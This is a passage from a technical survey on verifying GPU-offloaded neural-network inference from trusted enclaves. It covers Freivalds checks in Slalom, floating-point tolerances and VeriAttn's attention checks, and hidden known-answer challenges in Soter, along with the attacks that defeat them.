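Correct outputs pass for every possible s, so they reveal nothing. Until the first success, the attacker sees only rejections and can work out beforehand what to submit after one rejection, after two, and so on. The plan therefore amounts to a list of q errors that does not depend on s. Each error on the list passes with probability at most 1/|S|ᵏ. The chance that at least one of them passes is at most the sum of these probabilities:

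q/|S|ᵏ.

This step is called the union bound. It does not require the attempts to be independent, so it also covers Slalom's use of the same s in every layer. The k vectors within one check must still be independent of each other. With Slalom's range for S, the bound gives:

| Wrong outputs submitted | Chance that any passes, k = 2 | Chance that any passes, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
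| 1 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1.2 trillion |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1.2 billion |

Only wrong outputs count towards q, so an enclave can serve any number of honest requests without weakening the check. In 12 days, an attacker can make about a million attempts at one per second, or a billion at a thousand per second. Two repetitions are enough if the enclave draws a new s and repeats the setup after a set number of rejections. An enclave that restarts automatically with the same stored vectors should use a third repetition.

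An error that passes the check does more damage when the enclave reuses s, because any multiple of that error will also pass in every later inference until the enclave changes s. With fresh vectors, one forgery passing by luck doesn't make the next more likely to pass.

The size of S also matters more. With S = {0, 1} and a single repetition, an attacker who changes only the first entry of y passes the check exactly when the first entry of s is zero. Each such attempt reveals one entry of s, so the attacker can learn the whole vector in n attempts. With 2²⁰ possible values for each entry and two repetitions, a rejection rules out only about one possibility in a trillion.

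Some other methods of checking outsourced work tolerate rejections less well. Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that several schemes with a secret key guarantee soundness only until the worker learns that the verifier has rejected a proof, so the verifier must either keep rejections secret or repeat a setup that takes a lot of computation. Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein (2011), in *Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs*, designed a scheme to avoid this problem. Those schemes cover arbitrary computations, whereas Slalom's check covers only linear ones, for which a simple counting argument is enough to show that the check tolerates rejections.

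Slalom's stored secret does leak over a bounded number of queries, as Merbaum and colleagues object, but the union bound limits the leak. At Slalom's settings, an attacker would need on the order of a trillion rejected attempts before the bound became useless. Merbaum and colleagues' own check stores nothing secret and draws a new random vector each time, but it needs an encoded copy of the weights about three times as large as the original, and they call this storage a key bottleneck. For an enclave that can count rejections, storing a few million secret numbers seems like the better choice.

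### When reuse becomes unsafe

The union bound assumes that the attacker learns nothing about s except from rejections. If s leaks, the attacker can compute errors that always pass. Leaking Ws can be just as bad, because an attacker who knows W may be able to solve for s. The enclave must therefore encrypt and authenticate both if it stores them outside protected memory.

Chen and colleagues note that side-channel attacks, which mainly threaten secrecy, can also undermine integrity by exposing the secrets used for verification. Reusing a secret vector gives an attacker many more chances to measure it and keeps a leaked vector useful for longer. However, the dot products perform the same operations in the same order whatever the numbers are, so timing and memory access patterns reveal little.

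A weak random generator has the same effect as a leak. The enclave expands a short random seed into the entries of s, and Tramèr and Boneh's proof assumes that nobody can tell the result from true randomness. If an attacker can guess the seed, or make the enclave reuse a leaked one, a large S gives no protection.

After a weight update, a check that uses the old Ws rejects correct results from the new model and accepts results from the old one. The enclave has to recompute Ws or, if the update is a small change Δ, add Δs to the stored product. In training, the weights change after every batch. Tramèr and Boneh left that case open, but suggested using very large batches so that the enclave has many results to check for each set of weights.

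The argument also requires exact arithmetic. A floating-point check accepts small differences, so whether an error passes depends on the error's size as well as on s, and the bound q/|S|ᵏ no longer applies.

### Larger enclaves

The memory limit that shaped Slalom has largely disappeared on servers. According to Intel's *What Technology Change Enables 1 Terabyte (TB) Enclave Page Cache (EPC) Size*, SGX processors offered at most 256 MB of protected memory before the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips, which offer 512 GB each, or 1 TB in a machine with two. According to an earlier version of the same page, the older design used a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets the processor detect altered or outdated memory contents, but this took up space on the chip. The newer design replaces it with a form of encryption that scales easily. Intel therefore gained the extra capacity partly by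 giving up some protection against physical attacks on memory.

TDX virtual machines also have plenty of memory. Chen and colleagues used one with 128 GB, enough for all the models they tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters. It had 16 virtual processors as well. In SGX, Tramèr and Boneh had got no speedup from extra threads for VGG16, and a speedup of less than 1.5 times for MobileNet with four threads.

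Precomputation still saves time when generating text, even though an enclave of this size can hold W. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB. Chen and colleagues put the memory bandwidth of a modern server processor at up to 500 GB a second, so reading the weights takes at least 32 milliseconds per token. The stored products for two repetitions take about 20 MB at eight bytes per number, which the processor can read in a small fraction of a millisecond.

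For long prompts, an enclave with more memory than Slalom's can use a fresh vector for each check instead of reusing a stored Ws, with about 25% more work. With 8,192 tokens in a batch, checking a 4,096-by-4,096 layer takes 67 million multiplications per repetition with a stored Ws and 84 million with a fresh vector. Tramèr and Boneh found checks on whole batches impractical in SGX for lack of memory, but got good speedups from them outside the enclave.

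More memory also reduces the advantage of offloading, because the enclave can now run the whole model without swapping pages. Chen and colleagues compared their own design with Slalom-style offloading and with an enclave working alone. Their figures imply that Slalom-style offloading was at most twice as fast as the enclave alone for prompts of 6,000 tokens. When the models generated 10,000 tokens, Slalom-style offloading was slower than the enclave alone, mainly because attention data kept crossing between the enclave and the GPU. In that test, their design was 3.9 to 5.4 times faster than Slalom-style offloading and 2.2 to 3.2 times faster than the enclave alone.

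## Checking floating-point results and attention

Tramèr and Boneh designed their check for layers with fixed weights, but the attention modules of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, multiply activations by other activations. Each module has several heads that work in parallel. For each head, the network turns a prompt of L tokens into three matrices of activations, called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V). Each has L rows and d columns, where d is usually 64 or 128. The head then computes:

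1. the scores S = QKᵀ/√d, leaving out every pair in which a token would look ahead
2. the exponentials E = exp(S), entry by entry
3. the sum Z of each row of E, and the weighted sums of the values, U = EV
4. the output, which is each row of U divided by its row sum

Softmax consists of the exponentials and the division.

### Why attention strains the older division of work

A Freivalds check works on QKᵀ and EV, as on any matrix product. But both factors of each product change with every prompt, so the enclave cannot compute half of the check in advance, as it can for fixed weights.

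The size of S and E causes more trouble. Both have L rows and L columns, so a prompt of 6,000 tokens gives 36 million scores per head. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, for a total of about 37 billion scores, or 74 GB at two bytes each. On the TDX machine that Chen and colleagues used, data moved between shared memory and the GPU at about 15 GB a second, so moving all the scores once takes about five seconds. If the enclave computes softmax, the scores have to move to the enclave and the results back to the GPU.

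The enclave also has to compute all those exponentials. When Chen and colleagues timed attention on its own with 6,000-token prompts, Slalom-style offloading was slower than the enclave working alone on all four models they tested. If the GPU computed the exponentials too, the enclave could not check them with Freivalds' method, which does not cover softmax (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators*).

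### Honest results that differ

Exponentials are also a poor fit for Slalom's integers because they cover a wide range of values. With steps of 1/256, the exponential of any score below about −6.2 would round to zero. If the GPU computes them in floating point instead, the enclave has to account for rounding error.

In 16-bit floating point, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 and then adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two ones together first gives 2,050. GPUs split long sums among thousands of threads and may combine the parts in any order. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) notes that even repeated runs on the same GPU can give slightly different outputs.

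One response is to have the verifier check the rounding too. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) does this with an interactive proof that covers both a matrix product and the rounding step after it. The more common response is to accept small differences, which requires the verifier to choose a tolerance.

### The Gaussian check

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, by Ji, Mascagni and Li, adapts the check to floating-point numbers. The verifier draws each entry of the check vector s from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It accepts a claimed product C if every entry of Cs is within a tolerance ε of the matching entry of A(Bs).

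As before, let D = C − AB be the matrix of errors. Entry i of Ds is the sum of the errors in row i, each multiplied by its own entry of s. A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is also normal, so this entry has mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the length of the row, which is the square root of the sum of its squared errors. Let σ be the length of the longest row. The entry for that row lies between −ε and ε with probability 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number is below x. The other rows can only make acceptance less likely. With τ independent check vectors, a wrong product passes with probability at most

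(2Φ(ε/σ) − 1)^τ.

In an exact check, an error of 1 is as easy to catch as an error of a million. Here the size of the error decides almost everything:

| Size of the error, σ | Passes one test | Passes ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10ε | 8% | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| ε | 68% | 2% |
| ε/2 | 95% | 63% |
| ε/4 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

An attacker who keeps each error to a quarter of the tolerance will almost never be caught. An accepted result is therefore no longer guaranteed to be right, though it is unlikely to be wrong by much more than ε. With ten tests, the chance of missing an error falls to Slalom's bound of 2⁻⁴⁰ only when the error is at least about 13 times the tolerance.

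Repeating the test helps less than it does with exact arithmetic. Reducing the probability of missing an error to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 73 tests for an error of size ε and about 600 for one of size ε/2. Each extra test also gives an honest result another chance to exceed the tolerance, so ε would have to rise as well.

Ji, Mascagni and Li suspect that their bound is too pessimistic when only a few entries are wrong. I can't see why, because a single wrong entry makes only one row of Ds non-zero, so it passes the check with exactly the probability in the bound.

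A coordinated attack also meets the bound. If the errors in all 6,000 rows of a product are multiples of one pattern, they pass or fail the check together, so the attacker can alter every row with the same risk of detection as altering one.

The check comes from work on hardware faults. That work cites a supercomputer with 131,072 processors that had a soft error in its cache every four to six hours. It also takes ε to be close to the precision of the arithmetic, about 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹⁶, so almost any fault is much larger than ε. Language models usually run with 16-bit numbers, where a single rounding can change a value by 0.05%, so the tolerance has to be much larger.

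### Checking the weighted sums of values

In June 2026 Chen and colleagues built this check into VeriAttn, a system that sends all the large steps of attention to the GPU, including the exponentials. The enclave checks the returned values and computes only the row sums and the final division itself. The other layers can still use Slalom's method.

To check the weighted sums U = EV, the enclave draws a secret Gaussian vector w with d entries and tests whether E(Vw) and Uw agree within ε. With 6,000 tokens and d = 128, computing U takes 4.6 billion multiplications per head, while one test takes 37.5 million. Ten tests therefore take about one-twelfth as many multiplications as computing U.

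The model generates an answer one token at a time, and each new token adds one row to U. The enclave keeps the list g = Vw, which has one number for each token so far. For a new token with value vector v, the enclave only appends v·w to g. It then computes e·g, where e is the token's row of exponentials, and compares the result with u·w, where u is the claimed row of U.

Suppose d = 2, w = (0.5, −1), and the first two tokens have values (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then g = (−1.5, 0.5). A third token with value (2, 2) extends g to (−1.5, 0.5, −1). If e = (1, 2, 1), the enclave computes e·g = −1.5 + 1 − 1 = −1.5. The correct row is u = (9, 6), and u·w is also −1.5. If the GPU returns (9, 6.1), the two results differ by 0.1, so the enclave rejects the row only if ε is less than 0.1. But (9.2, 6.1) passes with any tolerance because its two errors cancel. The enclave must keep w secret so that the GPU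 cannot choose such errors deliberately.

After 10,000 tokens, a test takes about 10,000 multiplications per head, compared with 1.28 million for computing the row. This reduction depends on keeping the same w for the whole answer, since a new w would require recomputing the entire list.

### Checking exponentials with a product

The check of U assumes that E is correct. To test E without computing exponentials, VeriAttn uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Take one row of scores s₁, s₂, …, for which the GPU has returned y₁, y₂, …. The enclave has secret whole numbers a₁, a₂, …, each between 1 and N_a, and computes

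R = log(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂ × …) − (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …).

If every y is the exponential of its score, R is zero apart from rounding error. For scores (0, 1, 2) and coefficients (3, 1, 2), the weighted sum of the scores is 5. The product is 1³ × 2.718 × 7.389², or about 148.4, and its natural logarithm is also 5.

The enclave computes a weighted sum of each row's scores without computing the scores individually. Each score is a query multiplied by a key, so the enclave can add up the keys, weighted by the coefficients, and multiply the query by that sum once. Each row covers one more token than the row before, so the enclave only has to add one more weighted key to the previous sum. The test also checks the scores, because if the GPU computes the wrong scores and then takes their exponentials correctly, its product will not match the sum that the enclave computed from its own queries and keys.

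Whole-number powers need only a few multiplications, so one logarithm per row replaces thousands of exponentials. The product of thousands of numbers would become too large or too small for the processor to represent, so the enclave stores the product's scale separately. It also rejects any returned value that is zero, negative or not a number.

An attacker has to make the errors cancel. If δᵢ is the error in the logarithm of yᵢ, the errors change R by a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + …. A single error cannot cancel, because no coefficient is zero. If there are two or more errors, Freivalds' argument applies again, and they cancel with probability at most 1/N_a.

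### What the appendix proves

The enclave accepts a row if |R·w′| is below a tolerance ε′, where w′ is a random normal number. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues prove that a wrong row passes with probability at most

(1/N_a + (2Φ(ε′/σ′) − 1)^τ₁)^τ₂.

Here τ₂ is the number of coefficient vectors, τ₁ is the number of values of w′ for each vector, and σ′ is the smallest residual R that counts as detectable. The 1/N_a term applies only when at least two entries are wrong.

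The 1/N_a term covers errors that cancel exactly, but a check with a tolerance also accepts errors that roughly cancel. Suppose N_a = 256 and the attacker raises one logarithm by δ and lowers another by δ. The errors cancel exactly with probability 1/256, or 0.4%. If the check accepts residuals up to 10δ, the coefficients of the two logarithms only have to be within 10 of each other, which has a probability of 8%. Over ten coefficient vectors, the chance of passing rises from about 10⁻²⁴ to about 10⁻¹¹.

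The proof defines any change whose residual stays within the tolerance as ordinary rounding, not an attack. But the residual depends on the secret coefficients, so the same change can count as an attack with one set of coefficients and as rounding with another. The formula therefore does not bound the probability that a particular change to the exponentials passes the check.

The proof also assumes that the enclave draws fresh coefficients after the GPU has returned its values. In the main text, the enclave draws them in advance and uses one set for every row. This is safe the first time, as long as the coefficients stay secret. The pseudocode in the appendix uses separate coefficients for each row, but then the enclave cannot reuse its running sum of weighted keys. Forming a new sum for every row takes about as much work as computing all the scores, so the method's speed seems to depend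 on reusing coefficients, which the proof does not cover.

Multiplying R by the random number w′ seems to add little. It is equivalent to testing R against a threshold that changes at random, and a fixed threshold would catch every residual above it.

A fuller theory of proofs under rounding is only now appearing. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) extends interactive proofs, in which a verifier repeatedly questions a prover, to rounded numbers. The prover must send its values before the verifier draws the random number used to combine them, so it cannot tailor its errors to cancel in the combination. The analysis also tracks how much error rounding can add to an honest prover's messages.

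### Speed and fault tests

Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H20 GPU, using four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times faster than the older partition and 3.14 to 5.19 times faster than the enclave alone. With 10,000-token outputs, it was up to 5.4 times faster than the older partition.

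The GPU still has to send the exponentials to the enclave, so the amount of data transferred still grows with the square of the prompt length. VeriAttn avoids the return transfer and overlaps the remaining steps, so while the enclave checks one block of rows, the next block is in transit and the GPU is computing another.

For long answers, much of the gain comes from splitting attention between the enclave and the GPU. The enclave keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It computes attention over some of them while the GPU handles the others, then adds the two sets of sums. In these tests, the GPU could keep the keys and values of only 2,000 tokens, so under the older partition the enclave had to send the rest again for every new token. The H20 has 96 GB of memory, and 10,000 tokens take only about 1.3 GB with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The limit is therefore realistic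 for a GPU shared by many users, but a server with spare memory would gain less.

The checks themselves were 11 to 20 times faster than recomputation in the enclave. These are the times for Qwen3-14B, with ten repetitions of each check:

| Step | Check | Recomputation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials, 6,000-token prompt | 0.12 s | 2.34 s | 19.5 |
| Weighted sums, 6,000-token prompt | 0.036 s | 0.41 s | 11.4 |
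| Exponentials, one new token after 10,000 | 0.45 ms | 7.34 ms | 16.3 |
| Weighted sums, one new token after 10,000 | 0.27 ms | 3.73 ms | 13.8 |

For each of these four checks, Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with corrupted results and 1,000 with clean ones. The enclave caught every corruption and rejected no clean result.

However, these corruptions were easy to catch. The program chose entries at random and changed each by 1% of its value, or by 0.01 if the value was below 1. A change of 0.01 is huge for a small exponential. Subtracting it from any value below 0.01 gives a negative number, which the enclave rejects without running the test. An attacker would choose smaller errors and place them where they matter most, so the trials are good evidence that VeriAttn catches faulty hardware but provide little evidence about attackers.

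### Setting the tolerance

Chen and colleagues run the GPU on clean inputs, record the largest residual, and set the tolerance to twice that value. Suppose honest rounding gives each row an error of length ρ. Among a million random projections of such errors, the largest will be about 5ρ, so the tolerance will be about 10ρ. An attacker can then add errors a few times larger than ordinary rounding and usually pass the check.

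Using a single tolerance for all rows also helps an attacker who alters rows with small sums. The enclave divides each row of U by its row sum Z, so the same error has ten times the effect when Z is ten times smaller. Making the tolerance proportional to Z would remove that advantage. In the product test, rounding errors from the whole row add up in R, so the tolerance has to grow with the prompt's length, roughly as its square root if the errors are independent. In that case, a prompt four times as long gives an attacker about twice as much room to alter a single exponential.

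The GPU must also be free of attacker control during calibration, because an attacker could add slight noise to its results and permanently inflate the tolerance. Yao and colleagues warn that even without an attack, new devices or software libraries may push correct results outside the old limits until someone recalibrates.

If the tolerance is too tight, the enclave rejects correct results. Even if a check produces no false rejections in 1,000 trials, its true false-rejection rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so a 10,000-token answer needs 400,000 runs of each check. Even one false rejection per 100,000 runs would interrupt the answer about four times. Instead of stopping, the enclave can recompute the rejected step itself, which takes only 11 to 20 times as long as the check.

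Yao and colleagues compare two ways to set a tolerance in TAO, a system that needs no enclave. Anyone can rerun a model and dispute the provider's result, and the parties then narrow the dispute to a single operation. The first tolerance is the largest error that rounding could cause in theory. For a sum of n terms, it grows with n, or with √n if the rounding errors are independent. With 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, assuming independence makes this limit about 16 times tighter. To set the second tolerance, Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of GPU, measured how far the results of every operation differed, and multiplied those differences by three. For transformers, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

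They then attacked both with a program that had access to the tolerances and adjusted the result of every operation within them to try to make the model predict a chosen wrong answer. The attack never succeeded against the measured tolerances, which also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. Against the theoretical limit that assumes independence, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B. Against the worst-case limit, it succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts on that model and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older text model.

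The zero is limited evidence of security because the program chose its target tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. Even the easiest targets started about 18 points behind the winner in the scores the model uses to pick its next token. The attacks closed that gap by 0.8 points on average, and by about 2 points with the factor of three that TAO uses. That would be enough to swap two leading candidates whenever their scores are close. TAO also used 32-bit arithmetic. A single rounding error in 16-bit arithmetic can be 8,192 times larger, so the result may not carry over to VeriAttn's tolerance.

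### Small errors across many layers

The enclave checks each layer against the inputs it has already accepted, so ordinary rounding error from earlier layers does not count toward the tolerance of later ones. But an accepted error passes into the next layer, where an attacker can add another.

Rounding errors in an honest computation grow slowly with depth. *TTrace* (2025) measured rounding through 128 layers, more than most large models have, and found that the relative error stayed within a small multiple of the precision of the arithmetic. Yao and colleagues also found no steady growth with depth. When Chen and colleagues compared VeriAttn with ordinary attention over 100 generated tokens, the final scores differed by at most 0.0031 and the top choice was always the same.

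This evidence comes from runs without an attacker. Independent errors partly cancel, so 40 of them add up to about six times one error, whereas 40 errors that an attacker chooses to point the same way add up to 40 times. If each error is a quarter of the tolerance, all 40 pass ten tests per layer with a probability of about 97%. This figure ignores the part of the tolerance that honest rounding uses up. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) similarly assumes the worst case, that errors from successive layers never cancel, when it estimates how far results at two precisions can differ.

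A small drift often has no effect. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a threshold below which a network absorbs numerical noise and above which its output diverges. But a language model reads its own earlier tokens, so one changed token can alter everything after it. When candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, Yao and colleagues suggest choosing by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Honest machines would then produce the same token more often, and an attacker would have less control over which one is chosen.

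A provider that cheats to save money is much easier to catch than one that makes a targeted change, because a smaller or more coarsely rounded model produces errors far larger than ordinary rounding does. Some recent methods check the final output for this kind of cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's tokens with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. It can detect a model reduced to 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider prove that an audited answer stayed within a permitted distance of the full-precision model. Floating-point Freivalds checks are less mature for this purpose, and *Seal, Then Sample* includes them only as a diagnostic.

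### Reusing a Gaussian vector

An enclave can safely reuse the secret vector in an exact check because a rejection reveals almost nothing about the vector, whereas a rejection reveals much more if the check accepts results within a tolerance.

Suppose the enclave uses a single Gaussian vector w, and the attacker can see whether it accepts. The attacker adds an error d to the first entry of a correct row. Apart from rounding, the enclave accepts exactly when |d·w₁| is at most ε. The attacker can find the size of w₁ to two or three digits in about ten attempts by raising d after each acceptance and lowering it after each rejection. Finding the sizes of all the entries in a 128-entry vector takes about 1,300 attempts, and finding which entries have the same sign takes another 127. The attacker can then add errors of almost any size that cancel in the check. The coefficients in the product test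 are even easier to recover because they are whole numbers in a known range.

Using ten vectors makes the search harder but does not prevent it. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) studies a system that compresses each input with a fixed secret matrix and reports only whether the input is large or small. It shows that an attacker can learn nearly everything about the matrix from a moderate number of these answers. Inputs reported as large tend to align slightly more with the directions the matrix measures, so the attacker can find those directions by combining many such inputs.

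*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) reduced the number of queries to about k², ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the number of measurements. Adding randomness to the answers cannot raise this limit by much. The proof needs inputs with more than 40 × k entries. With ten Gaussian vectors (k = 10), that means more than 400, so the proof would apply to a linear layer with 4,096 outputs but not to an attention head with 128. The simpler search above still works against a head when the enclave uses only one vector.

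The safest response is to draw new secret vectors after every rejection. Until the first rejection, the attacker sees only acceptances, so the list of errors it will submit does not depend on w. The first large error on that list passes with at most the probability in the Gaussian bound, and if it fails, the enclave replaces w. The attacker therefore gets only one real chance at a large error with each set of vectors. Small errors still pass, as they would with fresh vectors.

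In attention, the enclave can draw new secrets for every prompt with little extra work, because the keys and values change each time and it has to recompute Vw and the weighted keys anyway. After a rejection in the middle of a long answer, it has to rebuild the list g. With ten vectors, this takes about as many multiplications as computing ten rows of U directly.

Reusing a vector helps much more for layers with fixed weights, because each new vector requires reading all the weights again. The exact integer check is the better choice for these layers because it allows reuse and does not tolerate small errors.

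## Hiding known-answer challenges among real inputs

An enclave can also test an accelerator by sending it an input whose correct output the enclave already knows. If the accelerator returns anything else, it is faulty or someone has tampered with it. Some systems mix these tests with the user's real inputs. Several papers call the tests fingerprints, but they differ from the fingerprint tests that identify which model a provider is serving.

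A correct answer to a challenge is only indirect evidence about the real result, because the challenge tests how the accelerator handled a different input. A Freivalds check instead tests the product the enclave is about to use. To rely on a challenge, the enclave has to assume that an accelerator unable to tell the two inputs apart would treat them alike. If an attacker can recognise the challenge, the accelerator can answer it correctly and still return a false result for the real input.

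*VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for running language models on a decentralised network, applies the same principle to whole requests. Its nodes cannot distinguish a user's request from one used to verify another node's work, so a node risks detection whenever it skips part of the computation.

### How much a hidden challenge protects

Chung and colleagues analyse the simplest version of this method, in which the verifier draws a random input r and computes the correct output F(r) before the real input x arrives. It later sends x and r in random order, and accepts the answer for x if the answer for r matches F(r). They compare this to reCAPTCHA, which showed website visitors one word with a known reading and another that software had failed to read. If x and r come independently from the same distribution, and the worker knows neither in advance, it can only guess which is which. A worker that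 falsifies one of the two answers therefore goes undetected half the time.

Adding challenges slowly lowers the probability that an attacker goes undetected. If the enclave hides c challenges among b real inputs, an attacker who falsifies one result at random goes undetected with probability b/(b + c). With ten challenges, that probability is about 9% for one real input and about 91% for 100 real inputs.

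The enclave would do slightly better by waiting for the 100 real results and recomputing ten of them at random. This finds a single false result 10% of the time instead of 9%, and it works even if the attacker can recognise every challenge. Both methods require the enclave to compute ten outputs, but with challenges it can do this work in advance, when it is less busy.

Hidden challenges are much better at catching widespread cheating. If an attacker falsifies a fixed share of all results without knowing which are challenges, ten challenges miss it with these probabilities:

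| Share of results falsified | Chance that ten challenges all miss it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

A provider that serves a smaller model for every request gets nearly every answer wrong, so one or two challenges are enough to expose it.

### Soter's challenges

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, USENIX Annual Technical Conference, 2022) describes a full system with hidden challenges. It is for a company that installs its model on a customer's device and trusts only the enclave there. The model consists of operators, single steps such as a convolution or a ReLU. The enclave sends each suitable operator to the GPU with a probability of 80%, first multiplying the operator's weights by a secret number to hide them. It always keeps the first two operators, so that an attacker does not know what input the first operator on the GPU should receive.

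A fixed set of challenges would not stay hidden for long, because the attacker sees everything that the enclave sends to the GPU and would notice the same inputs returning. The enclave could compute a new known answer each time, but it runs linear operators up to 30 times more slowly than the GPU. Shen and colleagues avoid both problems by making new challenges from old ones:

1. During setup, the enclave generates ten random inputs for each operator on the GPU, computes the correct outputs, and stores the ten pairs.
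2. Whenever it sends activations to the GPU, it selects some of these pairs and draws a random coefficient for each.
3. It multiplies the selected inputs by their coefficients and adds them up, which gives a new challenge. The same weighted sum of the stored outputs gives the expected answer.
4. It sends the challenge along with the real activations, and compares the GPU's answer with the expected one.

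For example, with the earlier weight matrix W = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the enclave might have stored the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4) with their outputs (19, 22) and (43, 50). Using coefficients 2 and 1, it combines the inputs into a new challenge, (5, 8), and the outputs into the expected answer, (81, 94). Multiplying (5, 8) by W gives the same result, but the enclave doesn't have to do that multiplication. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, combining all ten pairs takes about 82,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for running the layer.

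The integrity check took about 10% of the time per inference on both VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16 (4.56 of 45.01 milliseconds), and a transformer (73.77 of 759.74 milliseconds). The share was similar for the other four models that Shen and colleagues tested. The enclave's own computation took more than half of the total time, which makes the check's share look small. Relative to the GPU's computing time, the check added 32% for VGG19 and 36% for the transformer. Soter ran 1.21 to 4.29 times faster than an enclave that ran the whole model alone.

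### Why ReLU does not fit

Combining challenges works only if an operator is additive, meaning F(a + b) = F(a) + F(b), and also preserves multiplication by any coefficient. Multiplication by a weight matrix has both properties. Soter uses a weaker test to select operators, requiring only that F(μx) = μF(x) for a number μ. Shen and colleagues state that every operator that passes this test can also combine challenges.

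ReLU is a counterexample. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, but ReLU is not additive, since ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 whereas ReLU(1 + (−1)) = ReLU(0) = 0. This is also why a Freivalds check cannot cover it. A negative coefficient causes trouble even with a single stored input, because ReLU(−1 × 1) is 0, not −1. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small patch of an image, is not additive either. The maximums of the patches (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to 2, but the maximum of their sum, (1, 1), is 1.

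An enclave that used this rule for ReLU would expect wrong answers and reject an honest GPU. The problem affects many of the operators that Soter counts as suitable, since only 18 of the 41 in VGG19 and 311 of the 360 in the transformer are linear. In their conference slides, Shen and colleagues say that functions like ReLU have the scaling property only "under specific constraints", but they give the rule for combining challenges without restriction. Their tests produced no false rejections, so the code probably challenges only linear operators or avoids the problem in some other way.

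Most linear layers add a fixed vector, called a bias, after multiplying by W. A weighted sum of their outputs then contains the bias multiplied by the sum of the coefficients, so the enclave has to subtract the bias from each output before combining them and add it back once afterwards. Soter also computes in floating point, so the enclave needs to allow a tolerance when it compares a result with the known answer.

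None of these problems is hard to fix. The enclave can compute ReLU and pooling itself, as Slalom's does, and use challenges only for the linear operators. The paper also leaves open how a challenge would test a sequence of operators. It describes each challenge as a test of the operator that receives the enclave's data, but Soter often runs several operators on the GPU before anything returns to the enclave. A challenge could cover such a sequence only if every operator in it were additive.

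### What the 99.9% detection rate measures

Shen and colleagues report that Soter has a 99.9% probability of detecting any integrity breach within ten challenges. They say this figure comes from both theoretical analysis and experiments, but the section they cite, 6.4, contains only an experiment. In 10,000 trials, they randomly changed the parameters of operators on the GPU. The enclave detected every change, and in 99.9% of the trials it needed fewer than ten challenges.

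A changed weight affects every input that passes through the operator, including the challenges, so the experiment is good evidence that Soter catches weights corrupted by a memory fault or a careless attacker. But it did not test the only kind of attacker that challenges need to be hidden from, one who leaves the weights alone and falsifies selected results.

Even perfect hiding would not give 99.9% protection against selective tampering. Each transfer carries one set of real activations and one challenge, so an attacker who cannot tell them apart and falsifies the result for one at random escapes detection half the time. The chance of detecting at least one of ten such attempts is 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9%, but the first attempt alone has a 50% chance of putting a false result into the user's answer.

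To test whether the challenges were hidden, Shen and colleagues also measured the distances between randomly sampled challenges. These distances followed the same form of normal distribution as those for ordinary inputs, while the distribution for a fixed set of challenges looked very different. The test shows that simple repetition no longer gives the challenges away. But distances give little information about direction, so two groups of vectors can have the same distances within each group even if one varies in thousands of directions and the other in only ten.

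### The pattern in combined challenges

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this difference to recognise Soter's challenges. For example, suppose an operator takes three numbers, and the enclave has stored the inputs (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Combining them with coefficients a and b gives (a, b, 2a + b), so the third entry is always twice the first plus the second. Real activations, such as (3, 1, 4), almost never fit this pattern.

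Soter builds each challenge for an operator as a random linear combination of ten stored inputs. All of the challenges therefore lie in a subspace with at most ten dimensions, while real activations, which may contain thousands of numbers, almost always lie outside it. The stored inputs stay secret, but an attacker who watches enough traffic can work out the subspace they span. The attacker can then have the GPU answer every challenge correctly and falsify any real result.

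In simulations by Saini and colleagues, the attack failed until the attacker had seen enough challenges to learn the whole subspace, and then succeeded every time. With ten stored inputs, learning the subspace took about 20 inferences. They conclude that the attack also defeats another enclave system, TSQP, because TSQP makes its challenges in the same way.

Two obvious changes to the protocol did not help:

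- **Storing more inputs.** The attack still succeeded every time, and the time it took grew only in proportion to the number of stored inputs.
- **Combining a random subset of them each time.** The attacker had to watch more inferences, but the success rate still rose to 100%, because a combination of some of the stored inputs lies in the same subspace as a combination of all of them.

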